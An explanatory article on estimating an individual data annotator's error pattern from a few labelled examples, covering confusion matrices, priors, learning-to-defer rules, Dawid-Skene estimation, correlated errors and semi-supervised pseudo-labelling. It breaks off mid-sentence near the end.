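# Predicting one annotator's errors from a few labelled examples, and the cost of a separate model for each person

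## What an annotator's error pattern is and what predicting it is for

Data annotation means labelling items such as photographs, medical scans or online comments, usually to train a machine-learning model. An *annotator* is a person who does this work, such as a radiologist who marks a mammogram as suspicious or a crowdworker who scores a chatbot's answer. The *ground truth* of an item is the label that is treated as correct. It may come from a panel of specialists or from later evidence, such as a biopsy, and it can be wrong.

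Annotators often make mistakes, and some make far more than others. In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) had 20 people label about 10,500 photographs of animals from 15 classes that are easy to mix up. They compared the answers with identifications that several users of the naturalists' website iNaturalist had confirmed. Of more than 52,000 labels, about 67% were right. The average annotator scored 65.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between people, though part of that spread arose because the researchers gave some annotators extra training on some of the animals. People mostly confused animals within the same group of lookalikes.

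That regularity makes prediction possible. An annotator's *error pattern* is the way their labels depend on the correct label and on the item. It is written P(m | y, x, e), where x is the item, y its correct label, e the annotator and m the label that e gives. The evidence for it consists of triples of an item, its correct label and the annotator's label. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) calls a small collection of these triples a *context set*. Usually only a few triples are available. For example, a radiologist who joins a hospital might label twenty old scans whose diagnosis is already known, and the task is to predict from those twenty how the radiologist will label the next one.

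### Three levels of detail

The simplest description of an annotator is one number, the share of items they label correctly. A *confusion matrix* is more detailed and gives, for each correct class, the probability that the annotator chooses each label. With two classes, two numbers determine the whole matrix. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines them as a false-positive probability, P(m = 1 | y = 0), and a false-negative probability, P(m = 0 | y = 1). The most detailed description lets these probabilities vary between items of the same class.

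A hypothetical example shows why the single number is not enough. Two radiologists, Anna and Ben, read the same 100 scans, 50 with a tumour and 50 without.

| | Tumours labelled "tumour" | Clear scans labelled "clear" | Overall accuracy | Right when the label is "tumour" | Right when the label is "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% | 50 of 70 (71%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
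| Ben | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 80% | 30 of 30 (100%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |

Anna raises false alarms, while Ben misses tumours. The hospital should therefore accept Anna's "clear" and Ben's "tumour", but get a second reading when Anna says "tumour" or Ben says "clear". Overall accuracy also depends on how common tumours are. If only 10 of the 100 scans had tumours, Anna would score 64% and Ben 96%, even if both read scans exactly as before. Their confusion matrices would stay the same, because the error rates in them are calculated separately for each correct class.

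Real radiologists differ in this way too. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Individual readers caught 63% to 97% of the cancers and cleared 34% to 85% of the healthy women. Each reader saw only about 30 cancers, so chance could account for a good part of the variation in cancers caught. But each saw about 170 healthy women, and the range in how many they cleared is far too wide for chance to account for much of it.

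The more classes a task has, the more ways an annotator can be 80% accurate. Ramgolam and colleagues simulated ten annotators for a ten-class image task, each always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. All ten have the same accuracy, so we can't use it to tell which of them would label a picture of a truck correctly.

A confusion matrix treats every item of a class alike. Suppose Ben catches every tumour in fatty tissue and misses every tumour in dense tissue. His matrix gives a 60% detection rate for tumours, which is wrong for every individual scan. Herde and colleagues consider item-dependent errors the most realistic assumption, but also the one that makes training most demanding. In an earlier experiment with simulated annotators, *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) compared descriptions of annotator error ranging from a single number to a full matrix, with and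 without dependence on the item. The models that allowed for both class and item did best, but each annotator had labelled a fifth of the training data, far more than a handful of examples.

Annotators' accuracy can also change while they work. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In a simple image-labelling task, they found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. This change is called *drift*, and it means that an error pattern describes an annotator at a particular time.

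### Learning to defer

The main use of these predictions is *learning to defer*, which means training a system to decide, for each item, whether to answer itself or pass the item to a person. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that online content moderation often works like this. A model removes the obvious violations, and a moderator who understands the cultural context gets the doubtful ones.

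The best rule follows from counting mistakes. Let every wrong answer cost 1, whoever gives it. If the classifier answers, it should name its most probable class, and the expected cost is 1 minus that class's probability. If annotator e answers, the expected cost is 1 minus the probability that e is right about this item. The system should take the cheaper option, so it passes item x to annotator e when

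P(m = y | x, e) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x).

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) derived this form of the rule, which includes the individual annotator, in *Learning to Defer to a Population*. Earlier systems were fitted to one fixed person or a fixed list of people. Mou and colleagues have since added time, so the left-hand side can fall during a shift.

Suppose a classifier gives its top class a probability of 70% on an item, and two annotators work alternate shifts. The first has a 90% chance of labelling the item correctly and the second has a 50% chance. Under the rule, the system passes the item to the first annotator when they are on duty and keeps it when the second is. If the system had only the annotators' average, 70%, the rule would produce a tie and the system would have to treat both shifts alike.

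| Policy | 90% annotator on duty | 50% annotator on duty | Correct over equal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use each person's own figure | pass: 90% | keep: 70% | 80% |
| Use the average and pass | pass: 90% | pass: 50% | 70% |
| Use the average and keep | keep: 70% | keep: 70% | 70% |

Averaging loses ten correct answers in every hundred such items. The loss is the same whichever way the tie breaks, so the average doesn't help with the decision on this item. The loss disappears only when the annotators are all more reliable than the classifier or all less reliable. If they had been 90% and 80% reliable, their average would have led to the right decision for both.

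Tailor and colleagues produced the same failure in a simulation. They drew points from three clusters. Two clusters each contained a single class, and the third was an even mixture on which the classifier could only guess. The three annotators were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. A system trained on the average annotator deferred the points in the same region whichever annotator was available, so it deferred too much to the worst annotator and too little to the best. A system that also received 60 labelled examples from the current annotator deferred nothing to the worst annotator and the whole mixed cluster to the best.

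The error pattern supplies the left-hand side of the rule. The chance that an annotator is right about an item is the chance of each class times the chance that they recognise that class:

P(m = y | x, e) = Σₖ P(y = k | x) · P(m = k | y = k, x, e).

If the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 80%, and Anna's and Ben's confusion matrices hold for this scan, Anna will be right with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 68%. The scan should therefore go to Anna. If the classifier gives "clear" 80% instead, Anna's probability is 68% and Ben's is 92%. Using only their overall accuracy, we would predict 80% for both people in both cases.

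Nalisnick and colleagues argue that a person can beat the best possible classifier only by having information the classifier lacks, such as years of acquaintance with a patient. If the person sees only x, and their label has no further connection with the truth, their probability of being right is a weighted average of the classifier's class probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Actual classifiers fall short of the best possible one, so people have more room to beat them. The person's extra information also makes them hard to predict. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the component that decides when to defer must be accurate enough to identify where the person is better and where the classifier is, and that it cannot be this accurate when the person relies on things the system cannot observe.

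A system can model an annotator well enough to decide when to defer to them and still need their answers, because deferral requires only the probability that the annotator will be right. A hospital may know that a radiologist is right about nine in ten scans of a certain kind without knowing what the radiologist will make of the next one.

### Other uses

Deferring to a person can waste information the classifier has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a simulated case in which the classifier sees one feature of each item and the person sees another. Even a perfect choice between their answers falls short, because neither sees both features. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) combines the answers instead. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the probability, from the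 person's confusion matrix, that this person would give the label they gave if that class were correct. In one example, a person labelled a bear as a dog, the classifier gave "bear" a probability of 78%, and the combination gave it 74%. On a standard set of small photographs, the classifier erred on 6.10% of images, the people on 4.62% and the combination on 2.85%. Someone who is wrong 99% of the time on a two-class task is useless for deferral but excellent for combination, because the formula reverses their labels.

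Error patterns also help train classifiers on imperfect labels. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes the most common approach, which it calls forward correction. The training procedure passes the classifier's prediction through a model of the annotator's errors, then compares the result with the annotator's label. This avoids penalizing the classifier for disagreeing with a mistake the annotator was likely to make. *REALM* (2026) estimates reliability while training language models. This outperformed choosing one label per item beforehand, and it works even when each item has only one label, which rules out voting.

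A third use is interpreting the ratings that companies collect to train AI systems. Developers often fit a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer, to the pooled scores of thousands of annotators. Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS* that some people use a narrow range of the 0–100 scale, some use a wide range and some start from a higher baseline, so the pooled model fits an average rater who matches nobody. Giving each of 1,394 raters their own slope and offset, both pulled towards the group's values, cut the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%.

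### Error and perspective

Calling a harsh rater's labels "errors" is misleading, because the rater is applying a stricter standard, not making a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two tasks. Whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth has one answer, and an annotator who says no is wrong. Whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive may have no single answer, since two people can each apply a steady standard and disagree every time. The paper therefore defines a separate truth for each annotator, made up of a shared reading of the item plus a stable personal departure from it. An annotator makes a mistake when their label fails to express their own view, for example when they are tired and accept a remark they would normally call offensive.

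When a task has no correct label, the mathematics hardly changes. The correct label drops out of the error pattern, which leaves P(m | x, e), and the same methods then predict a person's view. Predictions are instead scored against the rating that the person actually gave, as in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026). The deferral rule loses its meaning, because there is no correct label against which to judge both the annotator and the classifier.

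The kind of task is not always obvious. Chew and colleagues examined 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed the labels and explanations two months later. When error meant departing from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between people (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it meant rejecting one's own earlier label, nearly all the variation was between people (1.19, against 0.05 for items). They conclude that individual truths describe this task better. With only four annotators, the result is tentative, and people who simply review their own work leniently would produce a similar pattern.

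*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that more than 30% of the examples in two well-known datasets of AI answer ratings contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. But we can't assume that annotators hold stable views either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator in one large dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of those gaps may be justified because the prompts were not identical, but neither a theory of mistakes nor a theory of perspectives will predict the rest.

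### Detail and sharing

One choice in predicting an individual annotator's mistakes or views is how detailed the description of that person should be. A full confusion matrix has two free numbers for two classes and 90 for ten, and describing errors that vary with the item takes even more. In the hardest setting that Ramgolam and colleagues tried, each annotator had supplied only 20 labels.

The other choice is how much of the model different people share. A *per-annotator model* learns from one person's labels and is used only for that person, while a *shared model* learns from everyone's labels and can still give a different prediction for each person. Xu and Jurgens (2026) find in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that the field has moved towards intermediate models, in which each annotator has their own parameters but the group's data help to set them. The two choices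 depend on each other, because a more detailed description of a person's errors needs more labels than that person is likely to provide, and other people's labels can make up the shortfall only to the extent that those people make similar errors.

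## Estimating one annotator's confusion matrix from a few labels

The obvious way to estimate a confusion matrix is to count the annotator's labels for each true class. If an annotator labels nine of ten tumours "tumour" and one "clear", those shares estimate one row of the matrix. Counting works well with thousands of labels, but twenty are too few to estimate every entry.

A matrix for K classes has K rows of K probabilities. Each row must add up to 1, so K(K − 1) numbers are free, or 90 for ten classes. Twenty labels spread evenly over ten classes give two items per row, so at least eight of the ten entries in every row are estimated as zero. Taken literally, the zeros off the diagonal mean that the annotator can never make those mistakes.

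The diagonal entries, which give the probability of labelling each class correctly, are unreliable too. If an annotator is right about a class with probability p, the share they get right among n items of that class has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this standard error for p = 0.8, and the chance that an annotator who is right half the time does at least as well on the sample as one who is right 90% of the time.

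| Items of the class | Standard error at p = 0.8 | Chance that the 50% annotator ties with or beats the 90% annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.09 | under 1% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 64 items per class, or 640 labels for a ten-class task. Twenty scans drawn at random from a screening programme might not include any tumours, but whoever assembles the context set can spread it evenly over the classes. This doesn't bias the estimates, because each row of the matrix describes only one correct class.

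### Imaginary counts

A better estimate combines the labels with a *prior*, which states how plausible different error rates are before any labels arrive. For a single probability the usual prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has the same effect as adding a imaginary correct labels and b imaginary wrong ones to the real labels. After s correct labels out of n, the estimate is

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

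Beta(1, 1) treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If an annotator labels two out of two items correctly, the raw proportion is 1.0, while the estimate with Beta(1, 1) is 0.75. That estimate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 99%, but it leads to more sensible decisions. Under the deferral rule, an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 1.0 on every class would receive every item, however confident the classifier was. With an estimate of 0.75, they would receive only the items on which the classifier is at most 75% sure.

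The *Dirichlet distribution* does the same for a row with more than two entries. It has one imaginary count for each label the annotator might give. To estimate an entry, we add its imaginary and real counts and divide by the total of both for the row. Analysts usually put a large imaginary count on the diagonal because most annotators are right more often than wrong. They put small counts elsewhere so that no mistake has a probability of zero.

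The size of these counts strongly affects the estimate when labels are few. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) presents a software package whose default prior is equivalent to eight imaginary labels per class, 60% of them correct. With two real labels per class, that prior contributes four fifths of the estimate. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of an estimate from two items, for an annotator who is usually right about the class and for one who is usually wrong.

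| Estimate from two items | Annotator right 80% of the time | Annotator right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Eight imaginary labels, 60% correct | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The strong prior gives the best estimate for the competent annotator and the worst for the one who usually gets the class wrong. This is a problem because individual estimates are most useful for unusual annotators. With 20 items of the class the problem is smaller, but the typical error of the estimate for the 20% annotator is still 0.13 with the strong prior, compared with 0.09 with counting.

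*VGGSounder* (2025), which built a test set of labelled video clips, used a much stronger prior for its in-house experts, with 50 imaginary counts on the diagonal. An expert would have to get about 50 items of a class wrong, and none right, before their estimated accuracy on that class fell to one half. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) applies the same mathematics to ready-made classifiers. It sets each classifier's prior from the consensus of all of them, then picks the items whose correct labels would be most informative. A prior for a person can likewise come from other annotators' labels.

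Another remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. Pullin and colleagues include a variant that gives each annotator one accuracy per class and spreads the mistakes evenly over the wrong labels, so ten classes require ten numbers instead of 90. They warn that it can misjudge very inaccurate annotators. Kerrigan and colleagues estimated a single number for the whole matrix. This required few labels, but the combination of person and classifier was often less accurate than with a full matrix.

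### A three-class example

Suppose a task has classes A, B and C, and an annotator has labelled four items of each. They labelled three of the A items as A and one as B, all four B items as B, and two of the C items as C and two as B. The prior adds 3 to each diagonal entry and 0.5 to every other entry, so each row has four real and four imaginary labels. The top left entry is (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75.

| Correct class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
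|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7500 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.0625 | 0.8750 | 0.0625 |
| C | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6250 |

Suppose a classifier gives a new item probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. We can first use the matrix to predict the annotator's label. The probability that they will answer B is 0.5 × 0.1875 + 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.3125 = 0.475. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.406 that they will answer A and 0.119 that they will answer C. The best guess is therefore B, even though the classifier gives A the highest probability, because this annotator uses B too often.

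Once the annotator says B, we update the classifier's probabilities by multiplying each by the entry for that class in the "Labelled B" column, then dividing by the sum of the products.

| Class | Classifier | × chance of the label B | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.09375 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8750 | 0.35000 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3125 | 0.03125 | 0.07 |

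The answer changes from A to B. Counting without the prior would give B a probability of 0.70, so the prior makes little difference for this label. It makes a large difference if the annotator says C. The annotator has never labelled an A or a B as C, so counting gives C a probability of 1, even though the classifier gave it only 0.1 and the counts come from eight items. With the prior, C gets 0.53.

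The variant with one accuracy per class would not capture the annotator's preference for B. It would split the mistakes on C items evenly between A and B. When the annotator labels an item B, it would give class B a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.74.

### How many labels are enough

The example uses the formula that Kerrigan and colleagues tested in 2021:

P(y = k | m, x) = P(y = k | x) · P(m | y = k) / Σⱼ P(y = j | x) · P(m | y = j).

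The formula assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that among items with the same correct label, the person's label and the classifier's output are unrelated. A blurred photograph that misleads both would break this assumption, and the formula would then count one source of error as two pieces of evidence. Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much information the two labels share once the correct label is known, where 0 means none. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, they found 0.03 to 0.04. On ImageNet-16H, which has 16 classes and deliberately distorted images, the figure rose from about 0.12 at the lowest level of distortion to between 0.31 and 0.36 at the highest, so the assumption is weakest on the hardest images.

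The formula improved accuracy on both CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. The error rates given earlier for small photographs come from CIFAR-10H. On the least distorted ImageNet-16H images, people erred 9.99% of the time, the classifier 11.1% and the two combined 6.62%.

Much of this gain came from the classifier's probabilities, which differ from one image to the next. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the classifier's top label, with a confusion matrix for the classifier, the combination erred on 4.71% of CIFAR-10H images, no better than the people alone. The probabilities also have to match how often the classifier is right. Suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time on each of two classes, "clear" and "tumour", and labels an image "clear". The formula gives "tumour" only if the classifier's probability for "tumour" is above 90%, so an overconfident classifier would override people too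 often. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore rescaled the probabilities with a single number, the *temperature*, which they also estimated from the labelled items.

They conclude that as few as ten labelled items are enough to estimate everything the formula needs. But ten items drawn at random from ten equally common classes leave three or four classes, on average, with no example, so those rows of the matrix come entirely from the prior. The prior needs no human labels, because its most probable accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on its own training data. Ten labels are too few to reveal which classes a person confuses, so the result shows that a generic matrix for a mostly accurate person is good enough for combining answers on CIFAR-10H.

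The generic matrix works less well when people are often wrong. On the most distorted ImageNet-16H images, people were wrong nearly 40% of the time. Kerrigan and colleagues scored the probabilities with log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes (lower is better). With ten labels, adding the human answers worsened one classifier's score from 0.85 to 0.89. With about 5,000 labels, the combination scored 0.79, better than the classifier alone.

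The experiments also don't estimate any individual's confusion matrix. About 50 workers had labelled each CIFAR-10H image, and Kerrigan and colleagues drew one of those labels at random for each image in both sets. The estimated matrix is therefore an average over many workers.

An average confusion matrix can be wrong for every annotator it averages. Suppose Anna catches every tumour but correctly labels only 60% of tumour-free scans, while Ben catches only 60% of tumours but correctly labels every tumour-free scan. Their average matrix is 80% accurate on both classes. If the classifier gives a scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour and one of them labels it "tumour", the average matrix raises that probability to 80%. Anna's own matrix would raise it to 71%, and Ben's to 100%. The experiments support the formula and show that ten labels can be enough to use it with a typical, accurate worker,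 but they don't show how many labels it takes to tell Anna from Ben.

### Estimating without the ground truth

So far the correct labels have been available. Often nobody has them, but an annotator's matrix can still be estimated if several people label the same items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method. Their model assumes that each item has one correct class, that each annotator labels it according to the matching row of their own matrix, and that annotators make their mistakes independently of one another. The method alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating the annotators:

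1. Guess the correct label of each item by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the ground truth, and count to estimate how common each class is and what each annotator's matrix looks like.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for each item. This means multiplying the frequency of the class by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if that class were correct, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1.
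4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose tumours are as common as clear scans. After a few rounds, one annotator appears to be right 90% of the time and two others 60%, whatever the class. The first annotator labels a scan "tumour" and the others label it "clear". The product for "tumour" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and for "clear" it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the probability of a tumour is 80%, even though most of the annotators chose "clear". In the next count, the scan enters every annotator's matrix as 0.8 of a tumour and 0.2 of a clear scan.

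In Dawid and Skene's data, described in R Documentation's *anesthesia*, five anaesthetists used standard forms to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of the five rated every form three times. Pullin and colleagues refitted the model with their default prior and found that most mistakes were off by one point. They estimated that the anaesthetist who rated three times recognised patients in the first category 86% of the time, with a 90% interval from 79% to 93%. The first-category row of that anaesthetist's confusion matrix rests on about 50 ratings, whereas 20 labels spread evenly over the four categories would have given it only five.

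A few items with known answers can make the estimates more stable. *VGGSounder* fixes the labels of the items whose answers its team trusts and starts each annotator's matrix from their errors on those items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human labels to start the estimates for two language models that sorted code comments. This approach suits a new annotator well, because twenty items with known answers can provide the starting matrix and the annotator's later labels can refine it, even where the correct answer is unknown, provided that other people have labelled the same items.

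The method fails if only one person labels each item. The majority vote is then that person's label, so every annotator appears perfect in the first count and the estimates never change. In *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) replaced the majority vote with a classifier's predictions. They trained the classifier on the raw labels, counted how each annotator's labels differed from its predictions, then retrained it with more weight on the labels that were probably correct. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

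This works because a classifier trained on everyone's labels tends to learn what they have in common, so an annotator who labels at random will disagree with it more often than a careful one. But the classifier must not memorize the mistakes, and each annotator must label many items. In one simulation, Khetan and colleagues had 1,000 classes and about 1,200 labels per annotator. They saw "little hope" of estimating a matrix with a million entries from these labels, so they let their simulated annotators confuse only ten classes. On real labels from a large photograph collection, where about nine people had labelled each image, their method did only slightly better than Dawid and Skene's. The resulting classifiers scored 0.451 and 0.447 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while a classifier trained on the collection's final labels scored 0.512.

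Kerrigan and colleagues replace the overall class frequencies in step 3 with a trained classifier's probabilities for each item. One human label per item is then enough to beat both the person and the classifier without any ground truth, although this takes more human labels than when the correct answers are available. *BayesPath* (2026) makes the same substitution for an AI system that reads pathology slides.

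Training the classifier and estimating the matrices together makes it ambiguous which of them should contain an annotator's mistakes. Suppose an annotator labels a fifth of all wolves "husky". A perfect classifier and a matrix containing that mistake would explain the labels, but so would a classifier that makes the mistake itself and a matrix with no errors. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) point out that infinitely many such pairs fit equally well. They favour the pair in which the annotators are least accurate, which moves the mistakes out of the classifier and into the matrices. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the model fits the annotators' labels perfectly and if, averaged over annotators, each label is given to items of its own class more often than to items of any one other class.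 A handful of labels per person won't produce a perfect fit, so the proof gives little assurance in that case.

### When annotators share errors

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of correctness, which is reasonable only if people make their mistakes independently. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) notes that annotators often confuse the same classes, and then the majority can be wrong. Using a classifier in place of the majority doesn't solve this. If nearly everyone labels wolves "husky", a classifier trained on their labels will do so too, and their estimated confusion matrices will show fewer errors than they really make.

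Medical statisticians use the same kind of model to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients who each took five tests. Four of the tests tended to miss the same infected patients, while the fifth made its errors independently. The fifth test also correctly cleared 99% of healthy patients, against 90% for the others. A model that assumed all five tests were independent underestimated the fifth test's 99% rate, and its 95% intervals contained the true figure in only 8.3% of the runs. A model that allowed for the shared errors among infected patients raised this to 96.9%.

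The likely explanation also applies to people. Suppose four radiologists trained at the same hospital all miss a certain kind of faint tumour, while a fifth from elsewhere spots it. Given four votes for "clear", the model estimates that the scan is clear and counts the fifth radiologist's correct answer as a false alarm. An annotator whose matrix looks poor may therefore be the only one who doesn't share the group's errors. If all the annotators share errors, the model would instead overestimate how accurate every one of them is, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*.

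Analysts can add shared errors to the model, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) points out that they need to know which tests depend on each other. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence among infected patients even when it is uncertain, because this reduces precision only slightly. They also found that treating one imperfect test as the truth was worse than wrongly assuming independence. When they treated the fifth test as the truth, although it missed about a third of infections, their estimates of how often the other four cleared healthy patients were 10 to 20 percentage points too low. A hospital would similarly underestimate how often its annotators clear healthy patients if it scored them against a senior colleague who misses tumours.

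AI systems that label data raise the same concern, since many of them come from similar models and training data. *JABER* (2026) estimates both whether a label is correct and whether the AI judges share a lasting bias, so it doesn't treat agreement alone as proof that the label is correct. Repeated labels from one source are not independent either, so when *BayesPath* collects several labels for a slide from the same AI system, it gives them the combined weight of one.

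The model also counts legitimate disagreement as annotator error, because it assumes that every item has one correct label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fitted Dawid and Skene's model to ratings of whether content was safe. According to the fitted matrices, annotators recognised unsafe items 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, close to guessing. The paper attributes this to legitimate differences of opinion.

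### What the matrix leaves out

According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), estimating a single set of error rates per class without ground truth requires assuming that an item's content influences the annotator only through its correct label. Mistakes must therefore come from inattention, not from bias about certain kinds of content. This assumption is more plausible when the labelling rules are clear enough to settle almost every case.

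The assumption that errors depend only on the true class is not plausible for Ben if he misses tumours only in dense tissue. Suppose the classifier gives a scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour, and Ben says "clear". Based on his matrix, which has a 60% detection rate, the probability of a tumour is then 29%. But the true probability is 0% if the tissue is fatty, and still 50% if it is dense, because Ben would have said "clear" either way. More labels would only make the 60% estimate more precise. The matrix would also change if Ben moved to a clinic where more patients have dense tissue, even if he read every scan as before.

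The annotator's own confidence can recover some of this information. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) extends the combination method to include people's confidence in their answers, which can distinguish a sure "clear" from a doubtful one. But confidence is available only after the person has looked at the item, so a system deciding whether to ask them has to base its prediction on the item itself.

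## Predicting one annotator's mistakes item by item

To predict which scans Ben will get wrong, such as those with tumours in dense tissue, a model has to use the scan itself. But a scan has many thousands of pixels, and Ben may have labelled only twenty scans. A model trained on those twenty alone would find many differences between the scans he got right and those he got wrong, and nearly all of them would be coincidences.

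Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, get around this by learning what matters in the images from the ground truth, which is plentiful. They use the annotator's own labels only to learn where that person goes wrong. Their method produces *pseudo-labels*, which are labels that come from a model but serve as training data as if the annotator had given them. It has three steps:

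1. Train a neural network to predict the correct label, using every image with a known correct label, then remove its last layer. The rest of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its *representation*.
2. Mark each of the annotator's labels right or wrong, and train a small predictor to tell the two apart from the image's representation. The predictor has a single layer, so it has few numbers to learn.
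3. Apply the predictor to every image the annotator hasn't labelled. If it predicts "right", the pseudo-label is the correct label. If it predicts "wrong", the pseudo-label is one of the other classes, drawn at random.

A deferral system is then trained on the annotator's real labels and the pseudo-labels. The representation can be reused for a new annotator, but the other steps have to be repeated.

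If one of the numbers in the representation tracks tissue density, the predictor can learn Ben's weakness from a few examples. But the network was trained to detect tumours, so its representation may leave out features that don't help with detection. The method therefore works best when the annotator's mistakes depend on the same features as the diagnosis.

Many deferral systems train the classifier and the deferral decision together, which requires the annotator's label for every training image, so pseudo-labels fill in the missing ones. Joint training lets the classifier concentrate on the items that the annotator gets wrong. A simpler approach is to train the classifier on all the ground truth, then use the few images the annotator has labelled to learn when to defer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) compared the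 two approaches on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated annotator who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the others. Separate training did better when the annotator had labelled only a small part of the data.

### Learning from images the annotator hasn't labelled

Twenty labels are few even for training a single layer, so Hemmer and colleagues also train the predictor on images that the annotator hasn't labelled, an approach called *semi-supervised learning*. One version of their method uses *FixMatch* (2020), an image classification technique that makes a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. The light alteration might shift the image slightly, while the heavy one might also distort its colours and contrast. If the predictor assigns a high probability to one answer for the lightly altered copy, that answer becomes the target for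 the heavily altered one. Otherwise the image isn't used in that round of training.

Training minimizes the sum of two penalties:

L = (1/l) Σᵢ H(rᵢ, f(light(xᵢ))) + λ · (1/u) Σⱼ 1[max qⱼ ≥ τ] · H(q̂ⱼ, f(heavy(xⱼ))).

The sum over i covers the l images the annotator has labelled, and rᵢ records whether label i was right. The sum over j covers the u other images. The predictor f is applied to the representation, qⱼ is f's pair of probabilities for the lightly altered copy, q̂ⱼ is the more probable answer, and τ is the confidence threshold. H is the negative logarithm of the probability f gives to the target, and λ is the weight given to the unlabelled images.

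Suppose the threshold is 95%. The predictor gives "right" a probability of 97% on the lightly altered copy of a scan and 60% on the heavily altered copy. Because 97% is above the threshold, "right" becomes the target for the heavily altered copy. The penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and training raises the 60%. If the probability on the lightly altered copy had been 80%, the scan would have added no penalty.

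FixMatch spreads confident answers to similar images, whether or not those answers are correct. This is a particular risk with a good annotator, whose few labels contain hardly any mistakes. Someone who is right 90% of the time will make no mistakes in 28% of random sets of 12 labels. A set like that contains only examples marked "right", and FixMatch would then tend to spread that answer to every other image.

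A second version of the method uses CoMatch, which also compares similar images when it sets the targets. *Semi-supervised Learning to Defer Algorithm for Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Jin and Wang, 2024) also uses semi-supervised learning, because expecting a person to label every case is unrealistic.

### What "right or wrong" leaves out

The predictor in step 2 learns only whether an annotator's label will be right or wrong, even in a ten-class task where the annotator can give ten different labels. Hemmer and colleagues argue that if a person doesn't systematically confuse particular classes, learning which wrong label they will give makes the task harder for no benefit. With two classes, predicting only right or wrong loses no information, because there is only one wrong label. But real annotators do confuse particular classes, such as the lookalike animals in Herde and colleagues'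 data.

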